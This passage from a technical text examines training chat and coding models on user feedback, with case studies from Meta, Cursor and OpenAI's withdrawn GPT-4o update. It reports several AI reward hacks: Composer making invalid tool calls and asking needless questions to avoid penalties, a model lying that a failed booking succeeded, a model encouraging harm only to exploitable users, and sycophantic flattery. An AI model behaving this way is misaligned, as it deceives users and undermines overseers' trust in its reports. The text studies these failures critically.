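The railway service can't interleave two drafts, because an answer made from half of each would make no sense. It could interleave the results of two search engines only if it showed users the passages as a list of links.

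### A complete test of one component

*LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (Ntimane and Cunha, 2026) describes a component test from start to finish. QuintoAndar, a housing marketplace in Latin America, runs an assistant called Concierge. One component turns a request into search filters, the search system returns matching homes, and the user sees the top five. The company added a re-ranker, a language model that scores how well each home fits the request, from 0 to 1, and then reorders the list.

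The team began offline, with 960,000 request-home pairs. A language model labelled each pair as relevant or not, and people who checked 1,000 of the labels agreed with 96% of them. The team measured ranking quality with nDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant homes come first. The original system scored 0.770 and the basic re-ranker 0.850. Adding each home's written description and statistics about the other homes in the list raised the score to 0.865. Detailed scoring rules lowered the score slightly, so the team left them out. A summary of the user's past preferences gave the best result, 0.889, but the live system couldn't supply this summary yet.

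The A/B test of the 0.865 version ran from 7 April to 8 May 2026, with users split equally at random and more than 200,000 recorded recommendations. The re-ranker raised the click-through rate, the share of recommendations that users clicked on, by 5.3% and scheduled visits by 4.8%. Both increases were statistically significant. Visits rose almost as much as clicks, so the extra clicks probably reflected real interest. The click-through rate stayed higher throughout the month, which is evidence against a novelty effect, although many house-hunters would have been new to the service each week.

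Clicks made a test of this size possible. By Miller's rule, 100,000 recommendations per arm are enough to detect a 5.3% lift if the original click-through rate is above about 5%. Repeated searches by the same person would raise the required click-through rate. Ntimane and Cunha give no confidence intervals, so the true lifts could be noticeably smaller or larger than reported.

They also had a language model compare the original and reordered lists for 3,944 requests, and it chose the reordered list 95% of the time. Clicks rose by only 5%, far less than that figure alone might have suggested. A small improvement can be enough for the model to choose the reordered list every time, but a user may click on the same home in either order, or on nothing. The model's criteria were also much the same as those in the re-ranker's prompt.

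The re-ranker added an average of 4.2 seconds to each response and about 7% to the cost of running the models. The A/B test result already reflects any clicks lost to the delay, since users in the new arm had to wait. The offline score and the judge's preference don't account for the delay, so a faster re-ranker with a slightly lower nDCG might have done better with users.

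## Results from products trained on user feedback

QuintoAndar tested one new component once. A company with millions of users can repeatedly train a model on users' reactions, test the new version on live users and collect their reactions for the next round. Meta has described one such round for its general assistant and 15 versions of a model for its chat characters. Cursor releases new versions of two models in its code editor every few hours.

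### Hearts as a reward

Users of the Meta AI assistant can leave a heart on a message by holding a finger on it, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained the assistant to get more hearts. They preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether new users were still active in their second week. When the share of hearts on the first day was ten points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This is only a correlation, which may arise because people who enjoy chatting to an assistant both leave hearts and come back.

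The researchers collected a million messages, including 100,000 with hearts. At the live rate, it would take about 100 million messages to get that many hearts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether a message would get a heart. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time.

Han and colleagues then checked the classifier against ten earlier versions of the assistant. Its average score for each version's answers to 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often live users gave hearts. A team could use such a classifier to discard weak candidates before an A/B test. But Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that the score stays reliable once a team trains a model to raise it.

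During training, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty. This is closer to repeated rejection sampling than to GRPO. Two more reward models, trained on annotators' choices, scored helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues fixed the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each run used 256 processors for one to two days.

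| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| 95% interval for the change | | 0.7% to 18.7% | 18.7% to 37.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

With a million prompts per arm, the three versions received about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts. The 28% rise is much larger than chance would be likely to produce, but the 9.7% rise is barely significant. By Miller's rule, a test needs 1.7 million prompts per arm to detect a rise of that size reliably. The analysis also treats every prompt as independent, although Meta randomised users, who may send many prompts each. If repeat use raised the variance by 17%, the smaller rise would no longer be significant.

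Han and colleagues report the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Percentages of a reward model's score mean little, because the zero point is arbitrary. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.07 points means the higher-scoring answer should win 52% of comparisons, and a gap of 0.25 points means 56%. The stronger setting made answers slightly but noticeably less helpful, but also brought 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

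Rewarding hearts also taught the assistant to end conversations. People often leave a heart as they finish a chat, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. In one conversation, the user typed gibberish several times and the model said goodbye after each message. Han and colleagues saw repeated goodbyes only at the stronger of two settings, but both settings halved the number of follow-up questions. They limited the problem by lowering the weight on hearts. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but haven't tested this.

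The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Answers became more cheerful but hardly changed in length. The classifier was bad at telling factual answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues consider it useful mainly for tone and style. A railway drafter trained this way might write friendlier replies about travelling with a cat but quote the pet policy no more accurately.

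### Fifteen versions of a chat model

*CharacterFlywheel* describes the model behind AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built the first seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight by April 2025. One cycle went roughly as follows:

1. Collect conversations with the current version, filter them for privacy and safety, remove near-duplicates and limit each character to 3% of the sample.
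2. Have annotators choose the more engaging of two replies and rewrite poor ones.
3. Train reward models on the choices.
4. Generate several replies to recent user messages, keep the best of each set if it scores high enough, and finetune on those.
5. Use DPO on a small set of preferences, mostly for urgent fixes to safety and style.
6. Train the model with reinforcement learning against a reward model.
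7. Run an A/B test for seven days, usually with 10% of traffic in each arm.

Users supplied the conversations, and their behaviour determined the results of the A/B tests. But most of the reward came from paid annotators, because Meta considered user signals too noisy to be the main source of reward.

The A/B tests measured the breadth of engagement (how regularly the average user engaged during the week) and its depth (how much users engaged, counting only those who engaged at all). Seven of the eight deployed versions raised engagement. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

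Depth can be misleading because it excludes everyone who didn't engage. A version that drove casual users away would raise the average among those who remained, even if nobody chatted more. This is unlikely to explain the gains in depth from versions 11 and 14, which also raised breadth.

Some of the gains in *CharacterFlywheel* had causes other than training on feedback. Version 9 let users ask a character for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. Version 10, which let the model send pictures unprompted and included other changes, raised it by another 2.1%. The chat model learned when to request a picture and how to describe it, and a separate image generator drew it. The paper also states that model updates don't fully account for the growth in engagement after launch.

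### Fresh prompts and reward models that age

Two further A/B tests each varied one training choice. In one, Meta trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning on conversations with either the latest version or earlier versions. Using the latest version's conversations gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. In the other test, GRPO gave 1.52% more breadth than online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to pairs of replies that the model has just written.

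Fresh conversations probably work better than old ones because the model is trained to write only the next reply, with the rest of the conversation fixed. In an old conversation, an earlier version of the model wrote the previous replies, so the current model is trained to continue chats that it would no longer have.

Reward models also go out of date. One trained on annotations up to September 2024 picked the annotators' preferred reply 72.5% of the time on that month's conversations, but only 56% to 58% of the time on batches from the next three months. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves instead of judging logged conversations, its accuracy on later batches was 50% to 51%, no better than guessing. Adding each new batch to the training data restored its accuracy without reducing it on old batches. A team that reuses an old reward model to save on annotation may therefore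 be training against a score that no longer predicts which replies people prefer.

Meta selected fresh conversations for training in which several replies to the same message received widely different scores from the reward model. GRPO learns most from such cases. Selecting the conversations with the lowest-scoring replies had over-represented role-play and romantic chats by a factor of four, because the reward model gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations.

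### How much annotators need to agree

Meta had three annotators judge each pair of replies in a sample of user conversations. It then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, all three judgements of every pair, and one randomly chosen judgement per pair. The table shows how often a reward model that scores each reply separately ranked the preferred one higher.

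| Training data | Tested against one random judgement | Tested against unanimous judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None of this data | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three judgements | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random judgement | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training appears to have achieved almost nothing when the model is tested against single annotations. On pairs where the annotators were unanimous, the gain is about four points, whichever data the model was trained on. Disagreement among annotators therefore harmed the test more than the training. A team with a limited budget could collect one judgement per pair for training and repeated judgements only for a smaller test set.

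The result is about which reply is more engaging, which is a matter of taste. *CharacterFlywheel* warns that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. In the railway service, three annotators who can't see the pet policy might agree on the wrong answer.

### The failure of version 12

Version 12 raised breadth by only 0.05% and reduced depth by 2.9%. On user traffic, the reward model had predicted a great success. It scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, whereas successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. On internal traffic, from staff and contractors, the win rate was only 43.7%, so by that measure version 12 was worse than its predecessor.

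This is an example of over-optimisation in a live product. Meta concludes that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could no longer judge reliably. The disagreement between the two win rates was a warning sign that could be detected without an A/B test.

Emoji use, one visible symptom, jumped in versions 11 and 12, and Meta changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce it. But emoji alone can't explain the failure, because version 11 also used them heavily and was one of the most successful versions.

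In a separate experiment, Meta removed emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes the increase to the conversations used as prompts, since a model tends to copy the style of earlier turns. Meta now cleans the prompts as well as monitoring the reward.

After version 12, Meta decided that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, win rates of 60%, 65% and 70.7% correspond to score gaps of about 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The ceiling limits how far one version may move before people judge its replies and a new reward model learns from them, but it doesn't limit the total improvement over many versions.

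Versions 13 to 15 kept to the ceiling and raised engagement again. The evidence for the exact ceiling is still thin, because it rests on one failure and Meta reports no trials between 65% and 70%. Watching for disagreement between two sets of conversations is easier to justify, because a real improvement should appear in both.

### Why thumbs stayed out of direct reinforcement learning

Meta trained classifiers to predict several user reactions to the characters' replies, including thumbs ratings, hearts and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. Comparisons between versions based on predicted thumbs up and continued chats matched those from the annotators' reward model fairly well. The team still concluded that these classifiers were unsuitable as direct rewards.

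One reason is that users seldom rate a useful clarifying question. Another is that they tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Rewarding thumbs would therefore encourage flattery, a problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o in 2025. The hearts experiment had a similar result with "bye". The classifiers also relied too heavily on whether the user had seemed satisfied earlier.

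The ratio of positive to negative ratings also differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A classifier could therefore predict many of these ratings from the kind of conversation alone, as Jung and colleagues had warned.

Han and colleagues tested whether ratings of single answers can replace choices between two answers, and found a loss of only 3% in accuracy. But they created the single ratings by randomly dropping one answer from each pair in a public dataset. This made every question equally likely to have a positive or a negative label, so their test couldn't show what happens when some questions get more positive ratings than others.

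Meta used predicted thumbs up and continued chats to help rank candidate replies for finetuning. One round of this is milder than reinforcement learning on the same signal, because choosing the best of k replies keeps the KL divergence from the original model below log k, however badly the classifier misjudges the replies. Repeating the selection over thousands of updates removes that limit, as the goodbyes in the hearts experiment show.

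### New versions every few hours

Cursor's users react to its models far more often than Meta's users leave heart reactions. Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts the suggestion with a keystroke or ignores it. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor turns accepted and rejected suggestions into a reward.

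In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion gives a positive expected reward only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further ones.

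In 2022, GitHub Copilot added a separate filter for poor suggestions, a small model that used 11 features to hide those users were unlikely to accept. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself, because what the model had learned about code could help determine when to make no suggestion. This training needs on-policy data, meaning data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases each new version to users and has data for the next training step within 1.5 to 2 hours.

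The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 30, but rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

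Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor can release a new version every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. Before release, each version must pass tests that include CursorBench, a collection of tasks from Cursor engineers' coding sessions.

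In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. According to Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness*, Cursor measures such outcomes by checking what share of the agent's code remains after fixed intervals and by using a language model to judge from the user's next message whether they were satisfied. A request for the next feature counts as satisfaction, and a pasted error report counts as dissatisfaction.

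These outcomes resemble the reward, so the test partly shows that Composer learned what Cursor trained it to do. The faster responses may also have helped reduce dissatisfied replies.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Both of Composer's published reward hacks avoided a penalty. Suppose success scores a and failure scores −b. An attempt that succeeds with probability p scores pa − (1 − p)b on average, which is negative when p is below b/(a + b). On such a task, any action that scores zero is better rewarded than trying. Tab's reward is meant to work this way, because making no suggestion is often the right response, but Composer's users had asked it to do work.

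Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to open a file. Its model, Composer, learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since discarded examples carried no penalty. Invalid calls earned no direct reward either. They probably became more common because training made valid attempts at hard tasks less likely, which shifted probability to other outputs. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the invalid calls and treating them as negative examples.

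In the other hack, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so asking a question carried no risk of a penalty for bad code. The share of its responses that contained edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring Composer's behaviour and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, though Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula. A flat penalty on questions would have been a poor solution, because Cursor still wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous.

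At Meta, training on hearts halved the number of follow-up questions, and training on thumbs ratings would have discouraged clarifying questions. At Cursor, the reward encouraged too many questions. Neither the hearts nor the edits measured whether a question was useful, so the number of questions rose or fell depending on which increased the reward. Before training, a team could list the actions its reward ignores, including discarded runs, and work out when each would score better than a genuine attempt at the task.

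Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with in a live product than on a benchmark, because real users trying to finish their work are less forgiving. They say each hack becomes a bug report on the training system. This works when the hack annoys users and their annoyance lowers the reward. In Cursor's own example, the company discovered the needless questions through monitoring, not through a falling reward. Meta's users left more hearts for the version that kept saying goodbye.

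### Later reports from Cursor

Cursor trains Composer only partly on user feedback. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes Composer 2's gains to further training on code and to reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, up from 44.2 for Composer 1.5. The simulated training also produced unwanted behaviors, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and Cursor added rewards to discourage them.

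Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise way to correct such habits. One bad tool call among hundreds has almost no effect on the final reward, so the model learns little from it. Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the tools that exist, and records how the hint changes the model's output probabilities. It then trains the model to produce the new probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. However, Cursor writes the hints itself and publishes no A/B results for the method, so it doesn't show that users' comments would work as well in their place.

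Composer 2.5 also found new shortcuts in simulated tasks. When asked to rebuild a deleted feature, it once recovered a missing function signature from a leftover cache file. No user would see this happen, and Cursor discovered it with automated monitoring.

Cursor has changed since these reports, so the A/B figures for Composer 1.5 describe a model at least two generations old. SpaceX bought the company for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. In July 2026, SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). By the end of November, Cursor had become Grok Build but had kept its agent harness, the software that gives the model its prompts and tools (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

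### Signals, delays and safeguards

| | Meta AI assistant | Meta's chat characters | Cursor Tab | Cursor Composer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal | Hearts, with annotators' choices for helpfulness and safety | Annotators' choices, with user reactions in a minor role | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Edits and users' replies |
| Delay before the signal | Usually short, but most messages get no heart | The time it takes to annotate new conversations | Seconds | Usually under an hour |
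| Time between versions | One round reported | About five weeks | 1.5 to 2 hours | Five hours or more |
| Main safeguards | Separate helpfulness and safety rewards, KL penalty, low weight on hearts | Win-rate ceiling, two sets of conversations, style checks, week-long A/B tests | A penalty for rejected suggestions | Tests before release, monitoring of behaviour |

Short delays keep the data on-policy and let a team repair a faulty reward within a day. They also mean that the feedback mostly captures faults users notice at once. If an edit by Composer causes a failure two weeks later, the reward from the first hour has already reinforced that edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents work for hours unattended, because users will then judge a finished piece of work.

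A company that releases a version every five hours can't give each one a week-long A/B test, so offline tests have to catch most failures before release. Jain reports in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that live tests still find problems that offline graders miss, such as code that looks correct but is awkward to work with. Cursor tracks several measures and looks for consistent movement across them, which makes it harder to mistake a hack of one measure for progress.

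A small team can copy the safeguards more easily than the feedback loops. At 10,000 runs a day and one heart per 1,000 messages, the railway service would need 27 years to collect as many hearts as Meta's classifier used, about 100,000. Collecting that many thumbs, at 200 a day, would still take 500 days. But the service could monitor how often the drafter asks questions or says goodbye, reserve repeated judgements for its test set, and be suspicious of an unusually high win rate.

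### What the company reports leave out

Han and colleagues are the most open about their statistics, reporting sample sizes, intervals and p-values for the main test. But they don't report whether the trained versions kept more users, although they chose hearts partly because of retention. Shorter conversations could well have reduced retention.

*CharacterFlywheel* gives formulas for breadth and depth without saying which actions count as engagement. It gives no confidence intervals for comparing fresh with old prompts or GRPO with online DPO, so readers can't tell from the 1.6% and 1.52% gains in breadth which choice matters more. Meta says it ran an A/B test for every model update and every promising change to the training method, but it published results for only a few of the training-method tests. If the others showed no gain, the published gains exaggerate what a typical change achieves.

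For Composer 1.5, Cursor publishes three percentages without sample sizes, confidence intervals or the length of the test. Chance may be a smaller concern than selection, because a product of this size can collect enough data quickly. If 80% of edits normally stay in the code, detecting a 2.28% relative rise takes about 7,700 edits per arm by Miller's rule. It is harder to rule out that the published result was selected from many, since Cursor could release 33 versions in a week at one every five hours, and readers see the results of only one comparison.

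Apart from version 12, these accounts describe few unsuccessful trials. Heule and Katz mention one in which Cursor tried a more expensive model for summarising long conversations, then dropped it because it made a negligible difference to the agent's quality. That result is as useful to other teams as a successful one, because it identifies a component that may not be worth upgrading.

The measures are also weak evidence of whether users were better off. If the cat's owner had to ask for the missing carrier size, the extra message would count as deeper engagement. A longer conversation with a chat character may mean that the user is enjoying it, is lonely or keeps being misunderstood, and *CharacterFlywheel* reports no measure of users' well-being. Whether code stays in a project is closer to a measure of real benefit, but programmers also keep code with faults they haven't found.

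Each company mainly trained one model within a larger product. At Meta, the chat model learned to request pictures, but *CharacterFlywheel* doesn't describe training the image generator on users' reactions. Cursor tests its harness separately, for instance by removing the code search tool to see which tasks depended on it. It also adapts the harness to each model, because models make more mistakes with unfamiliar editing tools. These results support training a single component while other people maintain the rest, but they don't show that feedback such as a heart or a rejected edit can train several components at once.

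## How optimising for approval can make a system worse

The best-documented case of a product becoming too agreeable is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and reviewed an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered ChatGPT's users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

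OpenAI tests many small training changes separately and then combines the promising ones. This update combined changes to the use of user feedback, to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and to the freshness of the data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

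It hasn't published the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. A user of the railway service insists that cats don't need a carrier. A candid answer corrects the user, and a flattering one agrees. The primary reward gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while a reward based on thumbs ratings gives them 0.6 and 0.9. A third reward, for up-to-date facts, gives both 0.5.

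| Weights on primary, thumbs and third reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.7, 0, 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The candid answer stays ahead when either new reward is added alone, but the flattering answer moves ahead when both are added, even though the third reward scores the two answers equally.

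The model did well in offline tests before launch, and the small group of users in the A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the launch process included no test for it. The company had to weigh the testers' unease against the favourable results, and it decided to launch the model.

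The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its launch process so that qualitative evidence of behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when an A/B test looks good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

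### Why the A/B test could not catch the fault

OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. All of these depend on whether users like the model, and the new reward had also trained it to be liked.

The railway service's share of thumbs up could rise from 70% to 75% because the drafter finds the right rule more often, or because it agrees with users who have the rule wrong. Running the test for longer wouldn't distinguish between these two causes.

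With version 12 of Meta's chat model, the reward model had misjudged what people liked, so an A/B test exposed the mistake. But the GPT-4o testers' ratings probably reflected what they liked accurately, so to detect the fault OpenAI needed a measure that could fall while approval rose, such as how often the model corrected a false belief.

### What this case can establish about causes

Restoring the old version removed the behaviour, so something in the update was responsible. OpenAI's evidence about which part is much weaker. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later account lists several changes, but says only that each "may have played a part" and describes this as an early assessment.

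Neither account reports an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs reward. To separate the effects of the three changes, OpenAI would need to measure sycophancy in eight versions of the model, one for each combination. Until then, it is unclear whether the thumbs reward was the main cause, a small contributor, or harmful only alongside the other changes.

One case also can't show how often training on thumbs ratings goes wrong. A company that adds a thumbs reward without trouble has little reason to publish a post-mortem. The GPT-4o case does show that a developer can withdraw a release within a week even after good offline results and a favourable A/B test. Evidence about the mechanism has to come from experiments.

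### Flattery in preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether annotators preferred answers that agreed with the user. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to predict the annotators' choices from these features.

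A model based on features of the answers predicted 71.3% of annotators' held-out choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but annotators also favoured truthful answers.

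The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with the user higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they lost to it 45% of the time. The 95% figure partly reflects the polish of the agreeing answers, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the brief corrections contained no supporting detail.

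Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often as reinforcement learning against this reward model progressed. These repetitions became less common when the reward model was used only to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) reply in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with the user is often right, as when a user says that cats need a carrier. They took three datasets of human preferences between answers and had a language model grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues used, comes from paid workers playing the part of users. Chatbot Arena's voters compare answers to their own questions. Community Alignment's annotators come from five countries. The table gives the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer,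 minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators have no general preference for flattery strong enough to explain sycophantic models. The first and third columns fit this conclusion. The middle column is more worrying for a team that trains on its users' ratings, because Chatbot Arena's voters are the most like product users, and they favoured agreement most when the moral claim was wrong. However, the three collections also differ in their questions and models, so the voters' role may not explain this result.

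A weak preference can still have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when optimisation enlarges an agreement bias in the reward, and the closed-form solution for RLHF given earlier shows how large the effect can be. In HH-RLHF, when one answer was more agreeable than the other, it won about 59% of the time. If a reward model turns this into a general bonus for agreement, the bonus is ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36. A drafter that flatters 10% of the time before training will then flatter 14% of the time after training with a β of 1, and about 80% of the time with a β of 0.1. This assumes that nothing else in the reward favours the candid answer. In real data, truthfulness also favours it, which may be why Sharma and colleagues saw some kinds of sycophancy fall.

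### Training on simulated users' thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are the main reward. They started with Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it with KTO on ratings from simulated users. After each round, the new version talked to more simulated users to collect ratings for the next round.

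In one setting, the assistant tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted the error, and within a few rounds the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use and approves when the chatbot encourages it, and the model learned to do so.

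Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users easy to exploit. When these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would expect to see two with such users, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none.

Standard tests missed most of this. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often hardly changed, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, they no longer differed from the original model's. Adding safety data, even as much as three quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations but improved the benchmark scores, so a team that relied on those scores would have thought the problem was solved.

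The researchers also used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter didn't flag this as harmful.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote their weaknesses into the prompts. They acknowledge that one of their four settings, in which users who follow harmful advice then have a good experience, is unrealistic. Unlike OpenAI and Meta, they also trained on thumbs ratings without a competing reward for accuracy or helpfulness. The experiment shows that a common training method can find and exploit such weaknesses where they exist, but simulation can't show how many real users have them.

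### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did use real people. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers and ten programming students judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run.

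| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

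Correctness barely rose in any of the three. Evaluators also became fully confident in more of the wrong answers. The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the few tests its evaluators thought to try.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and casts doubt on how naturally this result arises. During training, the program cut each passage so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. The reward model never received the passage at all, so it could not check whether answers were correct and could reward only how persuasive they were.

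Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model and supplying the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they truncated the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the model as well as on the missing text. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or the version with the other reward model. They examined the programming task only briefly and found that about a third of its prompts were also truncated.

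*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which Wen's team defends the design, arguing that many training systems shorten their inputs and that hurried judges can't check long documents anyway. This is a weak defence of the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads people, because the original paper didn't mention the missing passages. It is stronger as a description of user feedback, since a railway passenger who rates an answer hasn't read the pet policy either.

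The human results still hold for the models the evaluators saw. They show that people can approve more answers while the answers get no better. A team training a drafter can avoid the most severe form of this problem by giving its reward model the same retrieved passages the drafter receives.

### Models that follow the grader

In the experiments described so far, the model learned behaviour that happened to win approval. A model might also learn something more general: to work out what its grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards, and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. The team, from OpenAI and the safety research company Apollo Research, tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

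A reward-seeking model and an honest one behave alike whenever the grader rewards honesty, so the researchers had to set the two apart:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, claiming that the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite.
2. They finetuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
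3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far the behaviour moved with the grader's supposed preference.

Telling the model only about the grader would not have worked, because it might have assumed that users wanted the same thing.

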